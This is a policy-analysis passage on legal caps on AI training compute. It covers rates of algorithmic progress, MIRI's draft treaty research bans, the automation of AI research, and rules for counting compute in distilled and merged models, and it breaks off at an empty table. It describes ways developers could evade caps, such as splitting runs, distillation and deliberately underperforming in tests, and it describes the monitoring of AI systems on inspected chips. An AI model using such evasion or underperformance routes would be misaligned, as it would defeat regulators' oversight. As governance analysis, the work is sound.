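Drafters could write the falling-cap formula into the law with a fixed value of g. Companies would know the limit years ahead, and officials wouldn't have to measure anything or agree on each reduction. But if the rate is wrong, the error compounds. If the law assumed threefold improvement a year and the true rate was tenfold, the cap would be 37 times too loose after three years. With the two rates reversed, it would be 37 times too strict. A fixed schedule also can't respond to a sudden jump in algorithmic progress.

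An index would tie the cap to measured progress. Officials could choose a reference model and look each year for the least compute anyone had used to match it. If that amount had fallen by a factor of four, they would divide the cap by four. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would make the same comparison, but only as a guide.

The noise in these measurements would carry over to an automatic index. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's article. If that pace continued for a year, it would amount to a 244-million-fold improvement. Much of the difference probably reflects how inefficiently xAI trained Grok 4. A usable index would have to average over many models and limit how far any one result could move the cap.

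The measured rate of algorithmic progress can also depend on the choice of reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as the transformer. An agency that used an old reference model could therefore keep lowering the cap even when nobody had discovered anything new.

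The MIRI treaty and *Keep the Future Human* both have officials revise the cap case by case. Officials can then ignore an obvious outlier in the evidence, respond to a sudden jump in progress, and consider whether a gain applies at the scale of the cap. But every reduction requires a decision, and companies that expect to lose from it will argue that the evidence is inconclusive. Because the estimates are so far apart, that argument will usually be plausible. Under the MIRI treaty, a single council member could veto a reduction, leaving the cap unchanged while algorithms continued to improve.

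A law could reverse that default by combining a schedule with review. The cap would fall at a set rate unless officials agreed to slow the reduction, and they could speed it up after a sudden algorithmic improvement. A deadlock would tighten the cap instead of loosening it. The default rate would still be a guess, but an error could last only until officials agreed to correct it. They should be slower to relax the cap than to tighten it, because governments can't make people forget a better method once they know it. *The Closing Window* classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

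### Measuring progress that developers keep secret

Whether officials set the limit by an index or a review, they need to know how much compute the best developers now require, and developers have reasons to hide this. A better method is valuable to a company as long as its competitors don't have it. Under a falling cap, disclosing the method would also lead officials to lower the limit for everyone, including that company.

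Mertens and colleagues conclude that a meaningful part of recent efficiency gains is proprietary. They estimate that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The cap has to restrain the most efficient developer, but officials who relied on published models would learn only about progress in the open part of the field. If that developer's secret methods were ten times as efficient as the best published ones, a cap based on published models would be ten times too high for that developer.

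Post-training is particularly hard to observe. Epoch AI's article says too little public data exists to estimate a reliable trend. The main figure available was Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain a year, published without the reasoning behind it. If that gain multiplied with a threefold gain in pre-training, the total would be ninefold, close to the article's best guess.

Scher and colleagues propose getting the information from monitored runs, whose code and data the technical body can already access. Its officials would test the finished models at its facilities or in monitored data centers. Other governments may receive a summary of the results but not the model, which should make developers less worried about losing trade secrets. Officials would also watch for better ways of using existing models, since a new prompting method could make an old model much more capable without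 further training.

This would remove some of the largest errors in the outside estimates. Scher and Ho had to rely on uncertain figures for training compute, but the technical body could check the real ones. It could also run old and new training code side by side, as Gundlach and colleagues did with individual components, to measure how much compute a particular change saved. Because it would test models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP, it would be less likely to miss gains that appear only at scale.

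A developer could still make a model perform badly in the tests to avoid a lower cap. Officials with the training code might notice this, but only if they looked for it. The approved list limits the tests more. Monitored runs may use only accepted methods, so the tests would mostly measure what those methods can do with better data and more careful engineering. Someone with a secret new algorithm would avoid the monitored band, either by staying below 10^22 FLOP or by using hidden chips. The technical body could therefore find no improvement in the models it tested while a much better method existed elsewhere.

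*Keep the Future Human* would give regulators less information for adjusting the cap. Companies would report the compute used in training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, and many advanced systems would need an independent audit before deployment, in some cases with access to the model's internals. A regulator could use the reports and audits to estimate how capability was changing relative to compute, but the proposal sets no equivalent test for adjusting the cap. A developer that trained a highly efficient model below the reporting threshold and didn't deploy it might also avoid both the report and the audit.

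## Restricting algorithm research alongside the cap

Developers with limited compute can still make AI more capable by improving their algorithms, which weakens a compute cap over time. Governments that don't want to keep lowering the cap can try to slow this progress, so MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues worry that steady algorithmic gains would eventually make ordinary home computers enough for dangerous AI, and that new approaches to AI might need far less hardware. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

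### How much compute researchers need

A cap might slow algorithm research by itself, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the papers that introduced them. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2 (roughly 10^21 FLOP) or eight H100s.

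The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty leaves unmonitored could do that much arithmetic in about 42 minutes, at the speed its drafters assume.

These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work confirming that a method still helps in large models. People in the industry say that many ideas that look good in small tests scale poorly (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The compute used to develop new methods has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the typical innovation to need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, not counting those that take almost no computation. MIRI's cap would then be low enough to hinder this research.

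*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some algorithmic advances help even with little compute, and concludes that even the strictest hardware controls wouldn't stop progress. A cap would probably make new methods harder to confirm without preventing people from discovering them.

### What the treaty restricts

Article VIII of MIRI's treaty covers research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

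- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- ways to train a model across scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or to evade the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A better chip doesn't change how many operations a training run takes, but Scher and colleagues include chip design because a data center with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. They include manufacturing because a new production method could let someone make untracked chips.

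The article exempts research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks, provided it doesn't advance general abilities. A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body sorts the remaining work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "banned" research, which they must prevent. Governments are also barred from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research. The division can move these boundaries and extend them to other kinds of AI, such as systems modeled on the brain.

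The exemption is hard to apply because researchers often don't know where their work will lead. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on machine translation, which looks like a specific application, so an official reviewing the project in 2017 might well have allowed it. Scher acknowledges that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict. The treaty partly accounts for this by requiring each country to set up a secure way for researchers to report banned discoveries they make by accident.

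### The list of approved techniques

The treaty's second control is a list of approved techniques, which applies to any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The treaty's definition of methods covers network design, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, the selection and generation of training data, the division of work among chips, and reinforcement learning. It excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts.

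Once inspectors have approved the code, the developer can make small changes during the run if the technical body has cleared them in advance. Inspectors don't have to judge whether an unfamiliar method is dangerous, because they can stop the run if the method isn't on the approved list. An unlisted method would also be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

Scher explains how this could hinder a secret project. A group might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to use it. If inspectors monitor the large clusters, the group would have to show them its code to use one, unless it had enough hidden chips to train the model.

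Data is a weak point in these restrictions because a developer can improve a model with better training examples while using only familiar code. Scher expects such improvements to be hard to define and detect. The list also burdens legitimate developers. A company training a driving model with 10^23 FLOP might have to wait for officials to approve a new technique, unless they had exempted its work.

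### Policing ideas

*Why a research ban?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. It argues that a ban on publishing them would still deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

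How much that remainder matters depends on how many people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups in their notes on Article IX, which covers enforcement. Their main text puts the number of people with the skills to contribute to frontier research at "thousands or tens of thousands". The last column of the table applies the 99.9 percent guess to each group.

| Group | Estimated size | Number undeterred |
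|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Fewer than 1 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 5 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 70 |
| Employees of major AI hardware companies | 1 million | 1,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Thousands to tens of thousands |

If progress depends on the first two groups, a ban could nearly stop it, but if an outsider with basic training can make the next breakthrough, thousands of people might still be trying. The 99.9 percent figure is a guess. A government that ran a secret program could also protect its researchers from prosecution.

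Scher's more cautious estimate, also speculative, is that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10 percent of its earlier level. If efficiency triples each year, a hundredfold gain takes 4.2 years. With a tenth of the effort, the same gain would take 42 years if progress slowed in proportion. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers now duplicate some of each other's work and those who remained could concentrate on the best ideas.

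Under Article IX, each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher lists 28 measures that could help, including reviews of papers before publication, sting operations, and lie detectors, though the evidence doesn't show that lie detectors are reliable.

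To find hidden projects, Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At declared organizations, software could scan code and experiment records and alert a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious.

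### The cost to science and free speech

A ban on teaching and publishing certain algorithms restricts speech as well as laboratory work. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen creates it. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the Act's secrecy rule violates the First Amendment.

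The United States has made such rules before, but the precedent doesn't settle whether it could lawfully forbid someone to publish a training algorithm. Secrecy was also better suited to controlling nuclear weapons, because someone who learns how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, while someone who learns a better algorithm may already own the necessary chips. The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, is a closer precedent for cooperation by scientists.

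The restrictions would also affect exempt fields. A hospital could still develop a diagnostic model, but it couldn't benefit from general training methods that the restrictions had kept researchers from inventing. Safety research also overlaps with the banned category. For example, reinforcement learning from human preferences makes models both better behaved and more useful.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that theirs are necessary to prevent superintelligence. They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that they might have to be fairly broad within the field. They also suggest helping researchers who would lose their work. An international center founded in 1994 did this for Soviet weapons scientists by employing them on peaceful projects.

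Governments could also misuse the system. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. According to the treaty paper, however, the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a company or government that controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivaled power. That argument will persuade people who think superintelligence is close, but someone who thinks it is a century away would be accepting a loss of freedom to prevent a remote danger.

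### Software progress on fixed hardware

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They expect developers would soon be able to run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. Those systems would find better software, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers.

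Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In a simple model, one AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. The second pattern would produce infinite progress after eight months, so the model must break down at some point.

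Eth and Davidson measure this with a quantity called r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then takes longer or shorter than the one before by a factor of

2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. With r = 3, the fifth doubling takes less than five days.

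They conclude from past improvements in software and growth in the number of researchers that r is probably above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites later central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. If a hundredfold gain in efficiency takes 4.2 years at today's pace, it would then take about five months.

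The biggest doubt is whether AI researchers would run short of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get opposite answers from two models. In the first, extra thinking can largely replace extra compute. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra thinking achieves little without more compute. Long training runs could also slow the cycle. Eth and Davidson think developers could work around both problems, partly because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

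The same question matters for a compute cap. Forethought's scenario fixes the amount of hardware but lets a developer devote all of it to one training run, which MIRI's treaty wouldn't allow. If researchers need frontier-scale experiments, the cap would hold back AIs doing research as well as humans. If they can make up for limited compute by thinking more, the cap could fail much sooner than past rates of progress suggest.

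### When AI does the research

AI already does a good deal of this work. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote more than 80 percent of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Engineers there ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Code is only part of research, so the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision is more relevant. It rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

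Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges the company doesn't yet have a system that can design its own successor without help. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. But Chan and colleagues cite tentative projections that by mid-2028, AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects.

Article VIII requires each country to prevent banned research by any entity in its territory, so a company couldn't escape the rule by giving the research to an AI. Enforcement would be difficult, though, because the checks in Article IX involve interviewing people, following their careers and auditing their workplaces. A project that once needed a hundred specialists might need only a few people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* accepts that restrictions focused on human researchers would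 be "far less effective" once AI could automate the work.

Scher sees some advantage for inspectors, because close surveillance of an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of a person. On monitored chips, software could look for banned research in a model's instructions and output, or allow only approved models to run. Governments could also try to keep new models from becoming good researchers, for example by limiting code to 5 percent of their training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. None of these measures would work on a capable model running on hidden chips, which is all a secret project would need once AI can do the research.

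MIRI's treaty would let people go on using existing models. When MIRI drafted it in August 2025, it judged that those models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Anthropic's figures from a year later make that judgment doubtful for the company's leading models. Countries that signed a treaty now would have to monitor how people use such models or accept that some of the banned research would continue.

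### Caps without research limits

Proposals that restrict only compute avoid the problems of policing ideas, but they depend more on assumptions about algorithms. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which would use a cap to enforce a moratorium, explicitly assumes that compute will remain a strong proxy for how advanced a model is. It warns that a compute threshold may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build, and calls for flexible monitoring that can account for better algorithms.

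*Keep the Future Human* and the Pause Button paper would also let officials adjust the threshold. This can work only if officials learn of new methods in time, agree on each reduction, and never have to set the cap too low to enforce. A higher starting cap gives them more time. At threefold progress a year, Aguirre's cap would take about ten and a half years to fall to 10^22 FLOP, compared with 4.2 years for MIRI's. But if AI researchers made progress ten times as fast, Aguirre's cap would reach that level in about a year.

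## Counting compute in models built from other models

A lower cap accomplishes little if developers can split one large training run into several small ones. Developers often build on earlier models anyway, by fine-tuning a model that someone else released, distilling a large model into a smaller one, or merging several models, for example by averaging their parameters. Averaging three 7-billion-parameter models takes about 2 × 10^10 operations, a negligible fraction of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

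In each case the new model inherits abilities from someone else's training, and its own last run may be small. A limit on each run, as in MIRI's treaty, counts only the compute used in that last run. *Keep the Future Human* instead limits cumulative compute, which is the training compute of a model plus that of every earlier model that went into it.

### One run at a time

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, using gradient-based methods or other kinds of search and learning. The definition covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, repeated self-play and large automated searches for good training settings. A developer who tries hundreds of settings in one search would presumably have to count the compute from all the trials together. But no article of the treaty requires adding up compute across separate runs, and the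 definition doesn't specify when a run ends.

If a model existed before the treaty took effect, the treaty classifies any further training of it as post-training and limits each run to 10^23 FLOP. The model's original training compute does not count. A developer could therefore train Llama 3.1 405B with up to 10^23 more FLOP, although its original training far exceeded the treaty's main cap. If the original training counted, nobody could lawfully fine-tune such a model, even to correct a mistake.

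Because the limit applies to each run, a developer could do many runs that each stay under it. Nine runs of about 9 × 10^22 FLOP would together match the compute of the post-training that produced DeepSeek-R1. A developer could also do this with a new model, because the treaty's definition of post-training includes any run that follows pre-training. For example, they could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and add two runs of 9 × 10^22, for a total of 1.08 × 10^24.

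Inspectors could prevent this when they review runs above 10^22 FLOP, since they could ask how much training the model had already received. But refusing a run would be at their discretion, because the treaty doesn't require them to reject a ninth after approving eight.

The treaty requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. By its estimates, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in about 17 minutes, and a hundred such runs in 28 hours. If each of those runs stayed just under the threshold and continued training the same model, the developer would reach nearly 10^24 FLOP without requesting approval. Officials monitoring the data center could reasonably call this one run, since the developer kept optimizing the same parameters throughout. The drafters could remove the doubt by applying the threshold to all the training a model has received since the treaty took effect.

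### Everything behind the model

Anthony Aguirre's counting method in *Keep the Future Human* starts from a "compute causal graph". For any output of an AI model, the graph contains every digital computation that could have changed that output if its result had been different. An earlier computation that could physically have affected the output counts unless there is a clear reason to think it didn't. The graph includes both training and the preparation of the training data. If another AI produced some of that data, the graph also includes the computations behind that AI, and so on back through its ancestors. Tracing stops where a human has made a significant change to the input.

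A fine-tuned model therefore carries the compute of its base model, along with the compute used for fine-tuning and for preparing the new data. A distilled model, or "student", carries the compute of the larger "teacher" model that supplied its training examples. The total can be written as

C(M) = sum of c(r) for every r in A(M)

Here M is the finished model, A(M) is the set of all computations that contributed to it, and c(r) is the number of operations in computation r.

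Aguirre would use this count with a cap of 10^27 FLOP. The three hypothetical models below show how it would work with MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, and how the results would differ from those of a limit on each run. Multiplying every figure by a thousand gives the equivalent under Aguirre's cap.

Suppose a developer distills a model by training a teacher with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, using another 10^22 FLOP to generate answers with it, and training a new student on those answers with 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

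8 × 10^23 + 10^22 + 3 × 10^23 = 1.11 × 10^24 FLOP

The student is over the cap by Aguirre's count. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors could approve both training runs, and the compute used to generate the answers wouldn't count toward either, because it doesn't change any parameters. If the student were instead an older model that the developer was retraining, the 3 × 10^23 FLOP would count as post-training and would be three times the limit. The inspectors also have some control over distillation through the list of approved techniques, which covers methods of generating training data.

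**A merger of unrelated models.** Three developers each train a model from scratch with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and someone averages their parameters.

3 × (6 × 10^23) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The merged model is well over the cap by Aguirre's count, though the merger itself took almost no compute. Under MIRI's treaty, simple averaging may not count as a training run, because it doesn't optimize anything. A developer who searched for the best mixture of the three models would be optimizing, but the search would probably take less than 10^22 FLOP and need no approval.

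**A merger of related models.** A developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^23 FLOP, makes three fine-tuned versions with 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, and merges them. The total depends on how often the base counts:

- Once: 7 × 10^23 + 3 × (5 × 10^22) = 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP
- Three times: 3 × (7 × 10^23 + 5 × 10^22) = 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

The first total is legal and the second is more than twice the cap. Aguirre doesn't discuss merging, but defines the graph as a set of computations, and a set contains each item only once, so the first total fits that definition better. It also makes more sense, because the developer trained the base model only once. An official who added up the three parents' reported totals would get the second figure by mistake.

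To avoid that mistake, officials would need a record of each training run, not just a total for each model, and they would have to confirm that the three versions came from the same base. The developer could merge six fine-tuned versions of this size before reaching the cap if officials counted the base once, but even two would exceed the cap if they counted it every time.

### Problems with a full count

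Much of the training data for language models comes from the web, where a growing amount of text was written by other AI models. Aguirre's definition doesn't distinguish between a developer who deliberately distills a model and one who collects its output by accident. If a single unedited page by GPT-4 could have affected the new model, GPT-4's whole training run counts toward the new model's total under this definition, and that run alone is about 21 times MIRI's cap.

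Aguirre's higher cap would delay the problem but not remove it. A model trained on web pages written by GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 would inherit about 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 71 percent of the cap, before its own training began. Every other large model that people used to write web pages would add to the total.

Training code raises the same difficulty, now that AI writes most of the code at companies such as Anthropic. Changing the training code could change the resulting model, so a literal reading of the definition would include the compute used to create the AI that wrote the code.

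Aguirre's exception for significant human changes would exclude some of this material, but the appendix doesn't define "significant". Rewriting an AI's draft presumably counts as a significant change, but it is less clear whether correcting one sentence or picking the best of four answers does.

A generous interpretation would give developers an easy way to avoid counting a teacher model's compute. If editors spent five minutes on each of 100,000 examples, the work would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years for one full-time employee. A team of fifty could finish in a month. The student model would still acquire most of the teacher's knowledge, because the editors would have no reason to remove it. A strict interpretation would leave the problem of AI-written web pages unsolved, since people often edit these pages lightly before publishing them.

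If a developer trains several models and a person decides which to keep, Aguirre's definition doesn't count the compute used to train the rejected ones. Suppose a company trains twenty models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and an engineer picks the best. That model's total is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, although the company used 1.8 × 10^25. If software made the same choice, the definition would seem to count all twenty training runs, because a different result in any of them could have changed which model was picked. The legal total would then depend on whether a person or software picked the model, which has no effect on what the model can do.

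The exemption is still reasonable in many cases. The best of twenty runs is usually only somewhat better than the average one, and far less capable than a single run with twenty times the compute. Developers also need to run experiments, and a rule that counted the compute from every failed run toward the next model would penalize careful testing. But the exemption should depend on what passes from the rejected models to the finished one, not on whether a person was involved.

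A developer who downloads an open model may be unable to find out how much compute went into it, and one who pays to train a new model on the outputs of a company's model may know even less. Outside estimates are a poor substitute for the original developer's records. Estimates of GPT-4.5's compute, for example, differ by a factor of sixty, and that uncertainty would carry over to the total for any model trained on its outputs.

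Officials could treat any undocumented ancestor as over the cap. This would encourage developers to keep records, but would stop people from using many small, harmless models whose makers never recorded their compute. Officials could instead use the best available estimate, which would be more lenient but would reward developers for choosing ancestors with low estimates. Under either rule, a developer could hide that it had used a teacher model at all, because the teacher's answers are ordinary text and inspectors who examined the training data might not be able to tell which model had written them.

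*Models released before the ban.* With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a full count would make it illegal to modify any open model already over the cap. If a hospital fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on a few thousand medical records, the new model would count as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's proposal avoids this with its reset. Aguirre's doesn't need one, because the same model would use about 4 percent of its 10^27 cap. A full count is therefore much easier to combine with a high cap than with a low one.

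Drafters who wanted a low cap could combine the two methods. They could count every existing model as having zero compute on the day the treaty began, then add up all training compute after that. A developer could then give an old model up to 10^23 FLOP of further training in total across all runs, and a new model's total would include the full compute of any post-treaty models it was built from. This would stop developers from evading the cap by splitting runs, without outlawing the models people already use. It would also leave old web pages out of the count, though not pages written by models trained later.

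### Whether the sum measures capability

Adding up the compute makes sense only if the total helps predict what the finished model can do. A model with 1.11 × 10^24 FLOP of cumulative compute may be less capable than one trained in a single run of that size, because a student model can lose much of what its teacher learned, and two parent models may have learned the same things.

Distillation can nevertheless transfer much of a model's capability with very little compute. DistilBERT, for example, nearly matched its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's training run would therefore greatly understate its capability. Including the teacher's run brings the total to about 103 percent of the teacher's compute, which reflects the student's capability much better.

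In a larger case in January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One of these models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students. R1 scored 79.8 percent. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size directly with reinforcement learning, that model scored only 47 percent.

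DeepSeek didn't need much compute for the transfer. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the student trained on them twice, generating the examples and training the student would have taken roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, not counting rejected answers. That is less than half the threshold at which MIRI's treaty requires notice. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do this much computation in about three days.

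Neither way of counting compute is a good measure of this student's capability. Its last training run used a few times 10^21 FLOP, far too little to explain its score. The full count is about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with 4 × 10^24 from R1 and 3.5 × 10^24 from the original Qwen model. That is nearly twice the compute used for R1, which scored higher.

Instead of the full count, a rule could count only a share of the teacher's compute, in proportion to how much of the student's training data the teacher generated. This would solve the web problem, because one page among billions would add almost nothing. But it would count too little for DeepSeek's student, because a small set of well-chosen examples can matter more than a vast amount of ordinary text. Under the same assumption about length, R1's examples came to about 8 billion tokens, compared with the 18 trillion in Qwen2.5's original training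 data. The student's share of R1's compute would be about 0.04 percent, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

How well merging works depends mainly on how closely the parent models are related. Fine-tuned versions of one base model usually remain similar enough that their average still works. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, merged a Japanese-language model with two mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the same base. In results published in 2025, the merged model solved about 52 percent of a set of mathematics problems written in Japanese, while the best of its parents solved 30 percent. Sakana had to test many mixtures to find a good one, but it didn't have to retrain the parents.

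Models trained separately from scratch are much harder to merge. Each organizes what it learns differently, so a parameter in one model has no particular connection to the same parameter in another, and simply averaging them usually produces nonsense. The merger of unrelated models above would therefore have the highest compute count of the three examples and very possibly the least ability. A developer could get more out of those models by keeping them separate and training a small program to choose which one answers each question. This might never change the original parameters, so a rule about merging might not cover it.

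A full count gives a rough upper limit on how much training a model could have benefited from, so it will sometimes prohibit a weak model that was built from heavily trained ones. Counting only the last run would allow a student model that had copied most of a prohibited teacher's abilities. The second mistake is worse if the goal is to prevent superintelligence, but it is limited because a student that only imitates its teacher can't go far beyond it.

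That limit is weaker when developers select what the student learns. They can have a teacher answer the same question a hundred times, use software to check the answers, and train the student only on the correct ones. The student may then correctly answer questions on its first attempt that the teacher got right only occasionally. A developer could use each student as the next teacher and keep improving the model through a series of small training runs. Some of the compute would go into generating answers, which wouldn't count toward a cap on training runs.

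### How current laws count

Lawmakers have already had to answer some of these questions, though for laws that impose duties on developers rather than prohibit training. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act give the most detailed rules for what counts toward a model's cumulative compute. Developers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission treats everything a company does to a model after its main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the company can't restart the count by giving a new version a new name.

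If a developer merges models, the compute used to train all the parent models counts toward the merged model's total. The guidelines don't cover parents that share a base model, but the natural reading is that the base model's training compute counts once. The compute used to generate private training data with AI also counts, including for rejected samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 is included.

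The list of exclusions is just as important:

- the training of a teacher model used for distillation
- the generation of AI-written data that is publicly accessible
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- tests of a finished model
- failed experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something

The Commission excludes public AI-written data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. This avoids the web problem in Aguirre's method but would create a loophole in a ban. A developer could publish a teacher's answers online and then train on them, and even the compute used to write the answers would not be counted. A bigger gap is that the Commission also excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Its rules would therefore cover the merger of three unrelated models, which may be useless, but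 not a distilled student, which may be nearly as good as its teacher.

The Commission also lets developers use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is adequate for deciding who should file a report. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, however, the developer who merged three related models could report 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^24.

The guidelines have a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. A company takes on the legal duties of the modified model's provider if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. Even if another company had turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1, it would probably have stayed below the one-third threshold, because the post-training used an estimated 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 24 percent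 of V3's pre-training compute.

This test determines who is responsible for a model. It would work badly as a limit on how much a model can be improved, because three companies in succession could each add 30 percent of the original compute. Together they would almost double it, but none would pass the one-third threshold.

The Commission set its threshold relative to the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. MIRI's fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP is therefore stricter for larger models. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the limit would let a developer train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2.1 trillion more tokens, but Llama 3.1 405B on only about 41 billion. That suits the treaty's focus on the largest models. Under the European test, a company could use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 130 times MIRI's limit for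 one run, to modify the same Llama model before counting as the provider of the modified model.

Under the Commission's rule for missing records, a company that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For models in the AI Act's highest-risk category, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the substitute is about 3.3 × 10^24. Raising the threshold would also raise the substitute. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April that the Commission hadn't committed to changing the threshold.

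American state laws have less detailed rules. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows SB 53 closely, and counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company therefore can't keep a model below the threshold by dividing its training into stages, which would work under MIRI's limit on each run.

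The New York text is less clear about companies that modify other people's models. The compute count includes the original training run, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model would still be a frontier model. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that only did the fine-tuning could argue that it hadn't used that much itself.

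New York originally went further on distillation. The version the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). It defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Officials would have had to trace one model to the other and compare their capabilities.

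The cost requirement would have excluded most of the cases that matter for a ban. At the prices Scher and colleagues use, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times MIRI's cap. Distilling the hypothetical student model above would have cost about $310,000, and transferring R1's abilities to the Qwen model perhaps $4,000.

Lawmakers then removed the distillation rule, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table applies each set of rules to the three imaginary models. For MIRI's treaty, it shows the compute of the largest single run behind each model, because the treaty doesn't use a total.

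| Rules | Distilled student | Merger of unrelated models | Merger of related models |
|---|---|---|---|
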